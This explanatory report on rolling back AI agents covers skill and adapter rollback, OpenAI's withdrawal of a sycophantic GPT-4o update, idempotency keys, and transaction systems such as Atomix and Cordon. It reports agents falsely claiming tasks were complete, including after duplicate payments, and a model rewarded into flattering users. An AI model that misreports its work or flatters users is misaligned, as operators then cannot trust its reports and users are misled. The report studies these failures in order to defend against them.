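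Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw with the model Kimi-K2.5 over 30 simulated workdays. Accuracy was 21.4% without learning, 28.3% with skills, and 40.6% with skills and weight updates. In a second simulation, the agent passed all checks on about 9% of its file tasks in the first four days and 100% on days 12 and 14. They conclude that the weights had absorbed the rules in the skill library. That is plausible, but the agent still had the skills in its context, so the result does not show how well it would perform without them.

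MetaClaw's skill library only grows, so its rule for discarding sessions does not cover a rollback of the skills that leaves the weights unchanged. What such a rollback would require has to be inferred from the design. Suppose the library is at version 12 when the operator discovers that version 10 introduced a harmful skill, and returns to version 9. The sessions still waiting for training are all stamped 12, because MetaClaw has already discarded those with lower stamps. They also used the harmful skill, because each version keeps the skills of the one before. When the agent learns its next skill, the library advances from 9 to 10 and the rule discards only sessions stamped 9 or lower, so the sessions stamped 12 go into training. The operator can prevent this by never reusing a version number. If the version 9 skills are restored as version 13, the rule discards every session stamped 12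 or lower.

Discarding waiting sessions does not reverse training that has already happened, so the weights need a separate remedy. The operator would need a record of which library versions each adapter's training sessions came from, and would then restore the latest adapter trained only on sessions from version 9 or earlier. If each adapter continues from the previous one, all later adapters may also have inherited the harmful skill, even those trained on clean sessions.

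Experiments that withdraw skills suggest what happens if the operator keeps the newer weights anyway. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on a text-based game of household tasks, with skills supplied as text in the context. When the skills were withdrawn gradually during training, the finished model solved 87.9% of the tasks without them and 86.3% with them, so the weights had learned what the skills taught. When all the skills stayed in place throughout training, the model came to depend on them, and its success rate fell by 12.3 percentage points once they were removed.

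A skill kept in the context can still reach the weights. *AutoMaster* (2026) trained models on demonstrations by a teacher that had followed written skills. When tested without any skills, the models did better if their training input had included the skill text than if the text had been removed. Skills also transfer at different speeds. *SKILLC* (2026) withdraws the skills for each type of task once the model does about as well without them, and these withdrawals came at irregular intervals across task types.

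After a skill rollback, the agent may therefore keep following the withdrawn skill, or it may do worse than before it had the skill. The operator can check for both problems by running the same tasks with the current adapter and with one saved before the skill was added, using the restored library both times. The experiments all used helpful skills, so they do not show how strongly a harmful one would persist.

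### What the withdrawn model has already written

Restoring earlier weights changes what the model writes from then on, but not what the newer version has already written. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

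OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the likely cause. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The update did well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

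By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions that come before every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Other operators can follow the same sequence, since changing the system prompt takes effect quickly and gives them time to switch the weights, which is slower.

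OpenAI also found that users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that they did so in general. The behavior therefore depended partly on data that a weight rollback does not change. OpenAI describes returning to the earlier weights but does not mention repairing conversations or memories from the days between the update and the rollback.

Some of what the withdrawn version left behind therefore has to be inferred. Its answers remained in users' conversations. If a user continued one of these conversations after the rollback, the restored model would be given the flattering answers as its own earlier replies and might continue in the same tone. Any memories saved from those conversations could carry the effect into new ones. A later training run that used the ratings users gave during those days could also reward the same flattery again. Users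 may also have acted on the advice, which no change to the weights can reverse.

An operator can find such leftovers only if each output is labeled with the version of the model that wrote it. Motif 3 does this during training by tagging each session with the version of the weights that produced it. A deployed agent could add the same tag to its messages, memory records and file changes. After withdrawing a version, the operator could list everything it wrote and decide what to check. This is similar to tracing records derived from a false memory, except that the common source is a model.

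### Restoring a model that will continue to learn

Restoring the adapter file is enough to make the agent answer as it did before. To continue training the adapter from that point, the operator also needs the state of the training program.

Most training programs use Adam or a close relative of it. Adam does not simply follow the latest *gradient*, which indicates how each weight should change to improve the result on the current examples. For every weight, it keeps two running averages. In a simplified form that leaves out a correction for the first few steps, the rule is

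*m*ₜ = *β*₁*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*₁)*g*ₜ

*v*ₜ = *β*₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*₂)*g*ₜ²

*w*ₜ = *w*ₜ₋₁ − *η* *m*ₜ / (√*v*ₜ + *ε*)

Here *g* is the gradient, *w* the weight and *η* the learning rate, which sets the step size. The small number *ε* prevents division by zero. The averages *m* and *v* are the *optimizer state*. With the common setting *β*₁ = 0.9, the first step after a rollback takes a tenth of its direction from the new examples. If the operator restores the old weights but keeps the newer averages, the other nine tenths come from training that the rollback was supposed to remove. After ten steps, the old average still counts for about 35%. The agents that Mirtaheri and colleagues trained keep both adapter and optimizer state for a whole deployment, so a rollback would have to restore both. A training job that starts with fresh averages every night avoids the problem.

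The operator must also restore the *data position*, the record of which examples training has already used. Otherwise, training will skip the good examples used since the snapshot, and the restored model will never learn from them. Before restoring the position, the operator has to remove the bad examples from the training folder.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that a system can record enough to repeat a training run exactly. For each small batch of examples, the system logs their order, the random seed, the learning rate and the step number. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, this log was 0.037% of the size of one checkpoint. Repeating the run from an earlier checkpoint reproduced every weight and the complete optimizer state bit for bit. This required the same software and a single graphics processor.

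The log also lets an operator repeat a run without certain examples. The system replaces each unwanted example with a dummy that has no influence on training, so all the other examples keep their place, random seed and learning rate. This produces the model that the same run would have produced without the unwanted examples. In a test with a smaller model, leaving the examples out and closing the gaps always produced different weights. An operator then can't tell which differences come from the missing examples and which from the new order, although the weights are not necessarily worse.

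Repeating a run can take nearly as long as the original, because the system has to start from a checkpoint before the first unwanted example. If *m* unwanted examples are scattered at random through a run, the expected share of the run to repeat is about *m*/(*m* + 1), even if there is a checkpoint immediately before the first one. That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. When 5% of the examples were removed at random, repeating the run for the 2.8-billion-weight model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original.

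### Why subtracting an update doesn't restore the earlier weights

If the weights haven't changed since a bad update, subtracting that update restores the earlier weights, apart from rounding, but loading the old file does the same. After further training, subtraction would be a quick way to keep what the model has learned since, but the result differs from the weights the model would have had without the bad update, because each later update depends on the weights it started from.

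A model with a single weight illustrates this. Suppose the weight is 0 and a bad update moves it to 4. The next night, training on good data moves the weight half the distance to 10, from 4 to 7. Subtracting the bad update of 4 then gives 3, which is neither the original 0 nor the 5 that the good training would have produced starting from 0.

Experiments with real models also find that edited weights differ from earlier ones. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) trained a language model on new facts and then removed the strongest direction of change from each of its weight matrices. The edited model recalled 34% of the new facts and 88% of the old ones, whereas during training the model had recalled only 73% of the old facts when it recalled 34% of the new ones. No stage of training matched the edited model. The edit preserved more old knowledge in this case, but an operator would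 still have to test the result as a new model.

Later training can also hide a change without removing it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes ordinary fine-tuning of a model whose weights had been edited to change its behavior. The old behavior often returned to a large extent, but the edits were still in the weights. About 93% of the fine-tuning's effect along the edited direction did nothing to reverse them, so the old behavior must have come back through other changes to the weights. If an operator then subtracted the original edit, the changes that had compensated for it would remain, and the model's behavior would be hard to predict.

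### Rolling back adapter 8

The bookkeeping company can avoid most of these problems if it stores a short record with each adapter. For adapter 8, it would contain the following:

| Item | Entry for adapter 8 | Use in a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The original open model and adapter 7 | Identifies the weights to restore |
| Training data | The IDs of Monday's transcripts | Allows a new run without the bad ones |
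| Memory versions in those transcripts | 412 and 413 | Connects the adapter to the false account |
| Optimizer state | The averages at the end of Monday night's run | Needed only to continue from adapter 8 |
| Data position | Next transcript: the first from Tuesday | Shows where adapter 8's training stopped |

On Tuesday, the company stops the nightly training job. It then loads adapter 7, discards the KV caches, and ends any conversation that contains the false account. If the job keeps its optimizer state from night to night, the company also restores the copy saved with adapter 7. It sets the data position back to Monday's first transcript.

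Before the job runs again, the company removes the transcripts that contain the fraudulent email or the false account. A stricter filter would also remove everything else the agent wrote on Monday after reading the email. Training adapter 7 on the remaining transcripts takes one night at most. The new adapter should be number 9, even though it replaces adapter 8, so that nobody confuses the two in the logs.

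Adapter 8 was also in use on Tuesday until the company discovered the fraud. The agent may have written messages and ledger entries with it, and restoring adapter 7 doesn't correct them. If the agent tagged its outputs with the adapter version, the company can list those produced with adapter 8 and compare their account numbers with the supplier's confirmed details.

The same repair is much harder if the company discovers the fraud only on Friday. By then, three more training runs have produced adapters 9, 10 and 11, each starting from the one before. Subtracting adapter 8's update from adapter 11 would create an adapter that nobody has tested. The company can still restore adapter 7, but it then has to repeat up to four nights of training. Agents running on adapters 8 to 10 wrote the transcripts from Tuesday to Thursday, so even transcripts that never mention the supplier could be influenced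 by the false account. If the company excludes them all, the only transcripts left to train on are from Monday morning, before the email arrived.

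## Why can't sent messages and payments be rolled back, and what can be done instead?

Restoring the bookkeeping agent to Monday at 09:00 doesn't bring back the 4,000 euros, because the money is now in an account that the company doesn't control. Researchers working on recovery encountered this limit long before there were AI agents. Elnozahy and colleagues point out that a printer can't take back a printed character and a cash machine can't recover the money it has paid out. They treat the outside world as a process that exchanges messages with the system but never rolls back.

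In 1981 the database researcher Jim Gray made a similar distinction between *protected* actions, such as changing a database record, which a system can undo, and *real* actions, such as dispensing cash, which it can't. An agent uses tools of both kinds, and the call that edits a payment file may look much like the call that sends the payment.

### The output commit problem

Output commit is the rule that a system must never roll back past an output it has released. Elnozahy and colleagues trace it to a 1985 paper by Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini. In Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a system that writes its logs in the background may release a message once every earlier message that could have influenced it is in storage that survives a crash.

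The bookkeeping agent's payment depends on the fraudulent email, the record in memory, the edited payment file and the model's answer that ordered the transfer. If the log contains all of these, the company can recover from a crash at 10:11 by rebuilding the agent exactly as it was when it sent the order. If the model's answer is missing, the restored agent has to query the model again, and the new answer may order two installments instead. The bank then has one order for the full amount and two for half of it, a combination that no uninterrupted run would have sent.

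Incoming messages need similar care because the sender may be unable to resend them. Many systems therefore save each message to a log before processing it, which delays every output until the log is written.

However, output commit protects only against crashes, after which the operator wants the latest state. On Tuesday the company wants to roll back past a payment that the agent sent in normal operation, and even a complete log doesn't allow that. The company needs other ways to stop a bad payment before it goes out or deal with it afterwards.

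### The gap between acting and recording

A payment happens at the bank, while the record of it is in the agent's saved state, so the agent's software can't make both changes at the same instant. If the agent pays first and crashes before recording the payment, the restored agent has no record of it and may pay again. If it records the payment first and crashes before paying, the restored agent treats the payment as made and never sends it.

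Wu and colleagues tested both orders, acting before recording and recording before acting, in 96 small workflows. They caused a failure between the two steps, resumed from the latest snapshot, and counted how often the agent repeated an action or skipped one it had never performed.

| External action | Workflows | Failures when the action came first | Failures when the record came first |
|---|---|---|---|
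| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

The numbers are this high because the researchers placed every failure in the gap. In normal operation the gap may last a fraction of a second, and few crashes will fall into it. When the same researchers restored benchmark runs to random snapshots, the agent lost track of an external effect in only 40 of 1,735 runs, though mainly because few of those tasks had external effects. The experiment therefore shows that changing the order only exchanges one error for another, not how often agents pay twice. An operator can still choose the less harmful error. For example, a missing payment may be better than a duplicate, because a supplier will complain about the first but may not mention the second.

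A forgotten effect can also cause harm even if the agent doesn't repeat it exactly. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that requests a new login credential from a cloud service and crashes before it records the credential's identifier. The restored agent requests another credential and manages only that one. The first still works, but nobody is tracking it or will think to revoke it.

### Why an error doesn't prove that nothing happened

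After a restart, the agent's software can ask the bank whether the payment exists. It also needs to check when a payment request times out, even if nothing crashed. The bank may never have received the request, may still be processing it, or may have made the payment and sent a reply that was lost.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle this in a simulation of six services, including billing and email. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models. The simulation disturbed the agents' requests in known ways and kept a hidden record of what had really happened. The six strongest models produced these results:

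| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, reply lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| Carried out | Server error | 8% |
| Carried out 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| Delivered and carried out twice | Success | 74% |

These models rarely made a duplicate when only the reply was lost, because they usually checked the service's records before trying again. The same check failed when the request was still on its way, since the records didn't show it yet. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra handled late requests best but still made a duplicate in 25% of those runs, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. A request delivered twice produces no error, so the agent has no reason to check. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so an operator can't rely on the agent to notice the duplicate.

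Being able to check a request's result can even lead to more duplicates. The six models duplicated 28% to 31% of disturbed requests when they could look up the result, but only 13% when the service offered no way to do so. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened.

More careful checking can't solve the problem of late requests. Li proves this by comparing a request that is lost for good with one that the service carries out after a delay *δ*. An agent that always completes the task within time *T* when the request is lost must resend it before *T*. Let *λ* be the time a new entry takes to appear in the service's records. If *δ* is longer than *T* + *λ*, the agent sees the same thing in both situations until it resends. It therefore also resends when the original is merely late, and the service carries out both requests.

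Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay, but few services publish one. When requests were 90 seconds late, software that waited two minutes before checking completed 99% of tasks exactly once. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited an hour completed only 84% exactly once, and the average run took 50 minutes.

### Holding outputs until a snapshot is safe

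A system can hold each output in a buffer until it has saved the state that produced it. Remus (2008) does this for a whole virtual machine. It copies the machine's changes to a second server up to 40 times a second and buffers outgoing network traffic until the second server confirms the copy. If the first server fails, the second continues from the last confirmed copy, and nobody outside has seen output from any later state.

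The receiver doesn't have to do anything, but every message is delayed slightly. The delay matters to programs that exchange many small messages, but hardly to an agent whose model takes seconds to answer. The method fails if the crash happens while the buffer is emptying, because the second server can't determine which messages have left. Ordinary network protocols can resend lost data packets and discard repeated ones, but a bank will discard a repeated payment order only if it can recognize it as a repeat.

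A buffer of this kind would have delayed the 4,000 euros by less than a second, because nothing crashed. To stop the fraud, the company would have had to hold payments long enough to find mistakes. If it had released each payment on the evening of the next working day, it could have cancelled this one on Tuesday. Such a delay is acceptable for an invoice due in two weeks, but not for a payment that a customer is waiting for.

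### Two-phase commit

*Two-phase commit* makes several systems change together or not at all. A coordinator sends each participant a request to prepare. A participant replies yes only after saving everything it needs to finish or cancel its part, and it must then wait for the coordinator's decision. If every participant replies yes, the coordinator records the decision and tells them all to finish. If any replies no, they all cancel.

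With this protocol, the bank's record and the company's ledger would always agree. But the bank would have to take part, and if the coordinator crashed, the bank might have to keep the money locked while it waited for the coordinator to recover. *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System* (Skeen and Stonebraker, 1983) derives fundamental limits on how well such protocols can withstand failed computers and broken network connections.

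Most agents can't use the method. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary web services, mail servers and file systems don't offer it. Some services offer a related method called *Try-Confirm-Cancel*, in which a client reserves something and later confirms or cancels the reservation. Card payments often work this way. For example, a hotel can reserve an amount on a guest's card and collect it at checkout. An ordinary bank transfer has no reservation stage, but scheduling the transfer for a later date gives the company a similar chance to cancel.

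Two-phase commit wouldn't have prevented the fraud. The bank and the ledger would both have been able to complete the payment, so both would have voted to commit.

### Idempotency keys

An *idempotency key* is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. The receiver stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the receiver returns the stored result instead of repeating the action. The sender can therefore repeat the request with the same key until it gets an answer, and only one of the requests takes effect even if one arrives late.

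In the standard version of Li's simulation, only billing and one social network accepted keys. Li then gave every request that could cause a duplicate the same option and changed nothing else. Agents attached keys in 98% of the disturbed runs, without any software forcing them to. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The table gives the results for four of the models:

| What happened to the request | Duplicates with few keys available | Duplicates with keys available everywhere |
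|---|---|---|
| Carried out, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Carried out, but reported as a server error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch carried out | 25% | 0% |
| Carried out 90 seconds later | 61% | 9% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the second. When agents repeated a late request with its original key, none of 432 repeats produced a duplicate. The choice of agent software around the model made almost no difference. Automatic retries without keys, which many programming libraries include, lowered the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

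The operator's software should manage the keys, because a model may pick the wrong one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a timed-out request, its valid key and a second, useless key. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the useless key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the valid key every time.

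Liu and colleagues also say that a retry is justified if either the receiver guarantees that the original key still prevents a second effect, or there is proof that the original request ended without an effect and can't have one later. Adding a key only to the retry doesn't help, because the original request didn't carry it. Keys also expire, after 24 hours in the study's simulated service. Rollback adds the risk that a restored model will write a new key for the same payment.

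Suppose the company's software builds the key for the 4,000 euro payment from the invoice number, and the bank accepts keys. If the agent crashes at 10:10 and repeats the order a minute later, the company pays only once. If the company restores the 09:00 state on Tuesday at 11:00, a key that expires after 24 hours no longer prevents a second payment.

A longer-lasting key would cause a different problem. The money went to the fraudster, so the company still owes the real supplier 4,000 euros. The restored agent would try to pay the correct account under the same key, but a service like the billing one in Li's simulation would reject the payment because the key had already been used with different details. Someone at the company would have to approve the new payment and give it a new key. That is probably the right result, since the company should know it is paying the same invoice twice.

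### Compensation

*Compensation* offsets an earlier action with a new one, such as a refund for a charge. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described how to split a long database job into a *saga*, a series of steps that each take effect immediately and have a matching compensation. If a step fails, the system compensates for the finished steps, starting with the most recent.

Compensation requires the receiver to offer an opposite action, and the receiver may charge for it, as a hotel does for a late cancellation. Compensation also can't erase what happened between the original action and its reversal. Li's simulation counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, note that deleting a record can't retract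 a message someone has already received. They also warn that a compensation can time out like any other request. The agent then doesn't know whether the refund went through, and it needs a key for the refund as well to repeat it safely.

The company can ask its bank to recall the 4,000-euro transfer. That may work if the money is still in the fraudster's account, but by Tuesday it may be gone. Even a successful recall is a new transaction, so the ledger should show both the payment and its return.

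### Human approval

An operator can require a person's approval before every irreversible action. This requires no support from the receiver, but the agent has to wait, and the reviewer needs enough information to spot a mistake. Showing the reviewer only "4,000 euros, supplier's invoice" would probably not have stopped the fraud, because the invoice was genuine. The reviewer needed to see that the account number had changed ten minutes earlier because of an email, and then to call the supplier at a number already on file.

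An approval must also cover only one payment. Wu and colleagues show how a LangGraph workflow can pay twice under one approval. The workflow saved the approval in a snapshot and sent the payment, but failed while fetching the receipt. After recovery, the approval was still valid and the payment looked unsent, so the workflow sent it again. Linking the approval to a key that the payment service recognizes would prevent the second payment.

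### Atomix: sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Agents use many services with different rules, so recent systems combine several of these methods. Atomix groups an agent's actions into a *transaction*, meaning a set of actions that should take effect together. An *adapter*, here a small program around each tool rather than a set of model weights, assigns each action to a class:

| Class | Example | When the agent calls the tool | If the transaction succeeds | If it fails |
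|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | Runs immediately and returns the real reply | The reservation becomes final | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email or bank transfer | Atomix holds the request | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then writes a confirmation email. Atomix lets the reservations go through immediately but holds the email. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the others and discards the email, so the customer never receives a confirmation for a trip that doesn't exist. The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee.

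Before a transaction can take effect, the software around the agent *seals* it, which means that no further action can join it. Atomix then waits until earlier work on the same reservations or records has finished. It numbers the transactions and keeps a marker, called a *frontier*, for every resource. Transaction *T*, with number *e*(*T*), may take effect only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or changed.

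A resource's frontier reaches a number only when all lower-numbered transactions that use the resource have ended. If transactions 7 and 9 both change the same hotel reservation, 9 has to wait for 7, but a transaction that concerns a different hotel doesn't.

Holding outputs can stall an agent, because it often needs the reply before it can continue. For example, it can't write the confirmation email without the flight number. Atomix avoids most of this problem by holding only the irreversible actions. The airline and the hotel answer at once with real confirmations, and only the email gets a substitute reply saying it is queued, which is usually all the agent needs from an email.

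The objection still applies when an irreversible action returns something the agent needs. If the bookkeeping agent has to enter the bank's transaction number in the ledger, a "queued" reply isn't enough. The company could split the work into two transactions, ending the first with the payment and making the ledger entry in the second. But the ledger entry can then fail after the payment has gone out, which again leaves an action unrecorded. A service that lets the agent reserve first and confirm later avoids this, because the reservation can return a number before the payment is made.

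Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 customer-service tasks for an online shop, with faults in 30% of the tool calls. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. Most of the alternatives, including sagas, completed between 0% and 7%. Restoring a snapshot and repeating the later calls completed 53%, one task fewer than Atomix.

The difference was clearer for emails. In a second test, the transaction failed 500 times after the agent had asked to send an email that should then not have gone out:

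| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 0 |
| Snapshot and repeat | 200 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class | 300 |

All methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Try-Confirm-Cancel did as well as Atomix but required about 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much the results depend on the adapters. Atomix doesn't check whether a tool's class is correct, and it can't control calls that bypass the adapters. If a transaction contains two emails and the second permanently fails to send, the first has already gone out. Atomix's protection against duplicates after it crashes has passed only small tests of the code.

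Atomix would have held the 4,000 euro transfer until the transaction was complete and then sent it, because every step had succeeded. But it lets the operator add a check just before sending. The company could use this check to compare the account number with a list of confirmed accounts that the agent can't change.

### Cordon: checking the whole task before anything leaves

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on harm that becomes visible only when several steps are considered together. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that contain a password, summarizes them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but together they may send the password to people who shouldn't have it.

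Cordon treats everything the agent does for one task as a transaction. File changes go into a separate copy that the agent sees as its workspace, and outgoing messages wait in an *outbox*. Cordon also records which results each change and message came from. A transaction *T* may take effect only under this condition:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

*C*ₜ is the user's current intent, the agent's permissions and the operator's rules at time *t*. *E* is the set of external effects, and *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions. In words, the task as a whole must be permitted, all its external effects must still be waiting in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to undo the local changes. If the rules require a person's approval, that approval covers only one action, one recipient and a limited time.

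Every message in the outbox has an idempotency key and a status. If Cordon crashes after sending a message, it resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves the case for someone to review. A payment interrupted at 10:10 would probably wait for an employee, which is slower than an automatic retry but avoids paying again without knowing whether the first payment went through.

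The researchers built 45 workflows that each contained a harmful action. An unprotected agent carried out the action in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defenses stopped 14 in time, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. Since the same researchers designed the workflows and Cordon's rules, the perfect score shows that the rules cover these kinds of risk but is little evidence that they cover others. On two ordinary benchmarks, agents solved about as many tasks with Cordon as without it.

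Waiting for approval was the main source of delay. The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without protection and 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every request, an increase of 23%. When the reviewer rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because those runs ended early. Excluding the wait for approval, all the versions with Cordon were about a quarter faster than the unprotected agent. Real delays could be much longer, because an employee with other work may take hours to respond.

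Cordon's record of sources would link the 4,000-euro transfer to the edited payment file and the fraudulent email. If the company had a rule against using unconfirmed bank details from emails, Cordon could have stopped the transfer. It is less certain that Cordon could stop the payment for the supplier's next invoice, because that would be a new task and the false account would come from the agent's memory. Cordon could connect the account to the email only if the memory record is linked to its source.

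*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) also calls for external actions to take effect together or be compensated, but its tests don't cover this. Its data-analysis agent explores the data, runs code and checks the result in short cycles. If a check fails, the agent discards that cycle and tries again. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, it scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same Qwen model. In one part of the benchmark, keeping the results of failed cycles lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. This supports discarding failed work, but none of the tasks involved a message or payment that the agent would have had to take back.

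### Choosing the next step when the outcome is unknown

Even with these systems, an agent will sometimes get a timeout and have to decide what to do. Zhu and colleagues base the decision on what the service guarantees. Their software lists every situation that fits the evidence so far, such as "paid", "not paid" and "still on its way". It allows an action only if it would cause no new harm in any of them, however unlikely. The agent can query the service, wait, repeat the request, compensate, or hand the task to a person. The software certifies a task as complete only when the goal is met in every remaining situation and no pending request can undo it.

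In a test of this approach, two small open models each handled 29 simulated business cases twice, once with only the evidence and once with a planning program's recommended next step as well. The software blocked unsafe actions in both versions. The models reached certified completion in 30 of 58 runs with recommendations and 9 of 58 without. They falsely claimed that a task was complete 76 times with recommendations and 218 times without.

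The planning program may not be necessary. In a separate test without language models, the planner and a set of fixed rules each completed 28 of 37 cases. The planner took 9.5 seconds of computing time in total, and the rules took 0.14 seconds. An operator could therefore start with rules and leave the model out of this decision. However, the software had a full description of how each simulated service could behave, including possible future delays. A real bank's documentation rarely gives that much detail.

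Suppose the bookkeeping agent orders a legitimate payment on Monday at 10:10 and gets a timeout. The bank recognizes a repeated key for 24 hours, shows completed transfers within ten minutes, and guarantees to carry out an order within one hour or not at all. Until Tuesday at 10:10, the agent can safely repeat the order with the same key. After that, it has to check the bank statement. If the transfer isn't there, the agent can send a new order, because the bank can no longer carry out the original and a completed transfer would already appear.

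Without the one-hour guarantee, a missing entry doesn't prove that the payment failed once the key has expired. The agent should then hand the payment to an employee, along with the invoice number, the old key and the time of the first attempt, so that the employee can ask the bank what happened to the order.

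## What goes wrong when a restored agent starts running again?

An ordinary program restored to Monday at 09:00 would repeat what it did the first time if it received the same inputs. Recovery methods from distributed computing rely on this, or on a log that supplies whatever the program can't reproduce. The bookkeeping agent may act differently, because its model can write a different request from the same saved state and because the bank and the company's employees have continued working into Tuesday. *LogAct* (2026), which proposes a shared log for agents, lists both problems as reasons standard recovery methods don't carry over to agents.

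### Why the same state can lead to a different action

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. In a four-token example from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), the top token has a probability of 45% at temperature 2, 64% at temperature 1 and 87% at temperature 0.5. The formula doesn't work at temperature zero, so the software usually picks the token with the highest score then.

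Temperature zero removes the deliberate randomness, but the scores can still vary. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. A machine that keeps four digits gets 1,000 if it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds 0.4 again, but 1,001 if it adds the two small numbers first. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds long sums. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identifies this changing load as the main reason hosted models vary.

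A tiny difference in the scores matters only when the top two tokens are almost tied. But once one token changes, the rest of the answer may change too, because the model continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). The answers first diverged at around the 103rd token. When the lab made the software always add numbers in the same order, regardless of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

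Such changes are rare for any single token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports sparse differences, concentrated at a few positions, among thousands of answers from OpenAI's service with a fixed random seed. But an agent may write many thousands of tokens in a session, and its software turns some of them into actions. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a few tokens determine whether a customer-service agent looks up an order or passes the case to a colleague.

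An operator who runs the model can reduce this variation, because serving software has begun to adopt the batch-independent method, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes, but an operator who uses a hosted model usually can't. Even perfectly repeatable arithmetic helps only if the model receives exactly the same text, and after a restore it often doesn't. The context may now contain Tuesday's date, or a web page that has changed since Monday.

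Another solution is to log events and replay them, which avoids calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system in which the agent's code must take the time and any random numbers from the recorded event or a repeatable generator, instead of reading the clock or generating random numbers directly. Code that breaks this rule works normally the first time, but on replay it causes an error at the first event that doesn't match the log.

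After a mistake, such a log helps only up to the point where the agent should act differently, because from there the model has to generate new answers. The agent frameworks that Wu and colleagues studied generally have no such log for the steps after a snapshot, so they call the model and the tools again.

### Five ways a resumed run can fail

Wu and colleagues describe five failures that can follow a rollback even when the snapshot is intact and the rollback software works correctly.

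*Missing state* means the snapshot leaves out something the agent needs to continue safely. For example, an agent checks a configuration file and its framework saves the result "validated", but the file is on a temporary disk outside the snapshot. After a crash, the system rebuilds the file from its original template. The restored agent still has the "validated" result, so it installs the rebuilt file, which nobody has checked.

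With *mismatched saved states*, the snapshot includes all the necessary parts, but they form an inconsistent cut. The bookkeeping agent might be restored with a conversation in which it has already corrected an account number, but with a payment file from before the correction. It would then have no reason to look at the file again.

A *changed outside world* can cause problems even when the agent's internal parts all fit together. A rollback restores the agent's old state but leaves the outside world as it is now, so assumptions that held when the operator took the snapshot may no longer hold. For example, suppose the snapshot includes a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents, and one of them later leaves the company. After a rollback, the agent uses the old list and sends the next document to a former employee.

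*Divergent replay* means the agent repeats a step and gets a different result that matters. Suppose an agent runs a random selection of checks on software before releasing it. The first selection finds a defect, but the agent crashes before saving the result. After the restore, it draws another selection, which misses the defect, and releases the software. Repeated rollbacks make a faulty release more likely. If each selection has a 20% chance of missing the defect, the software has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

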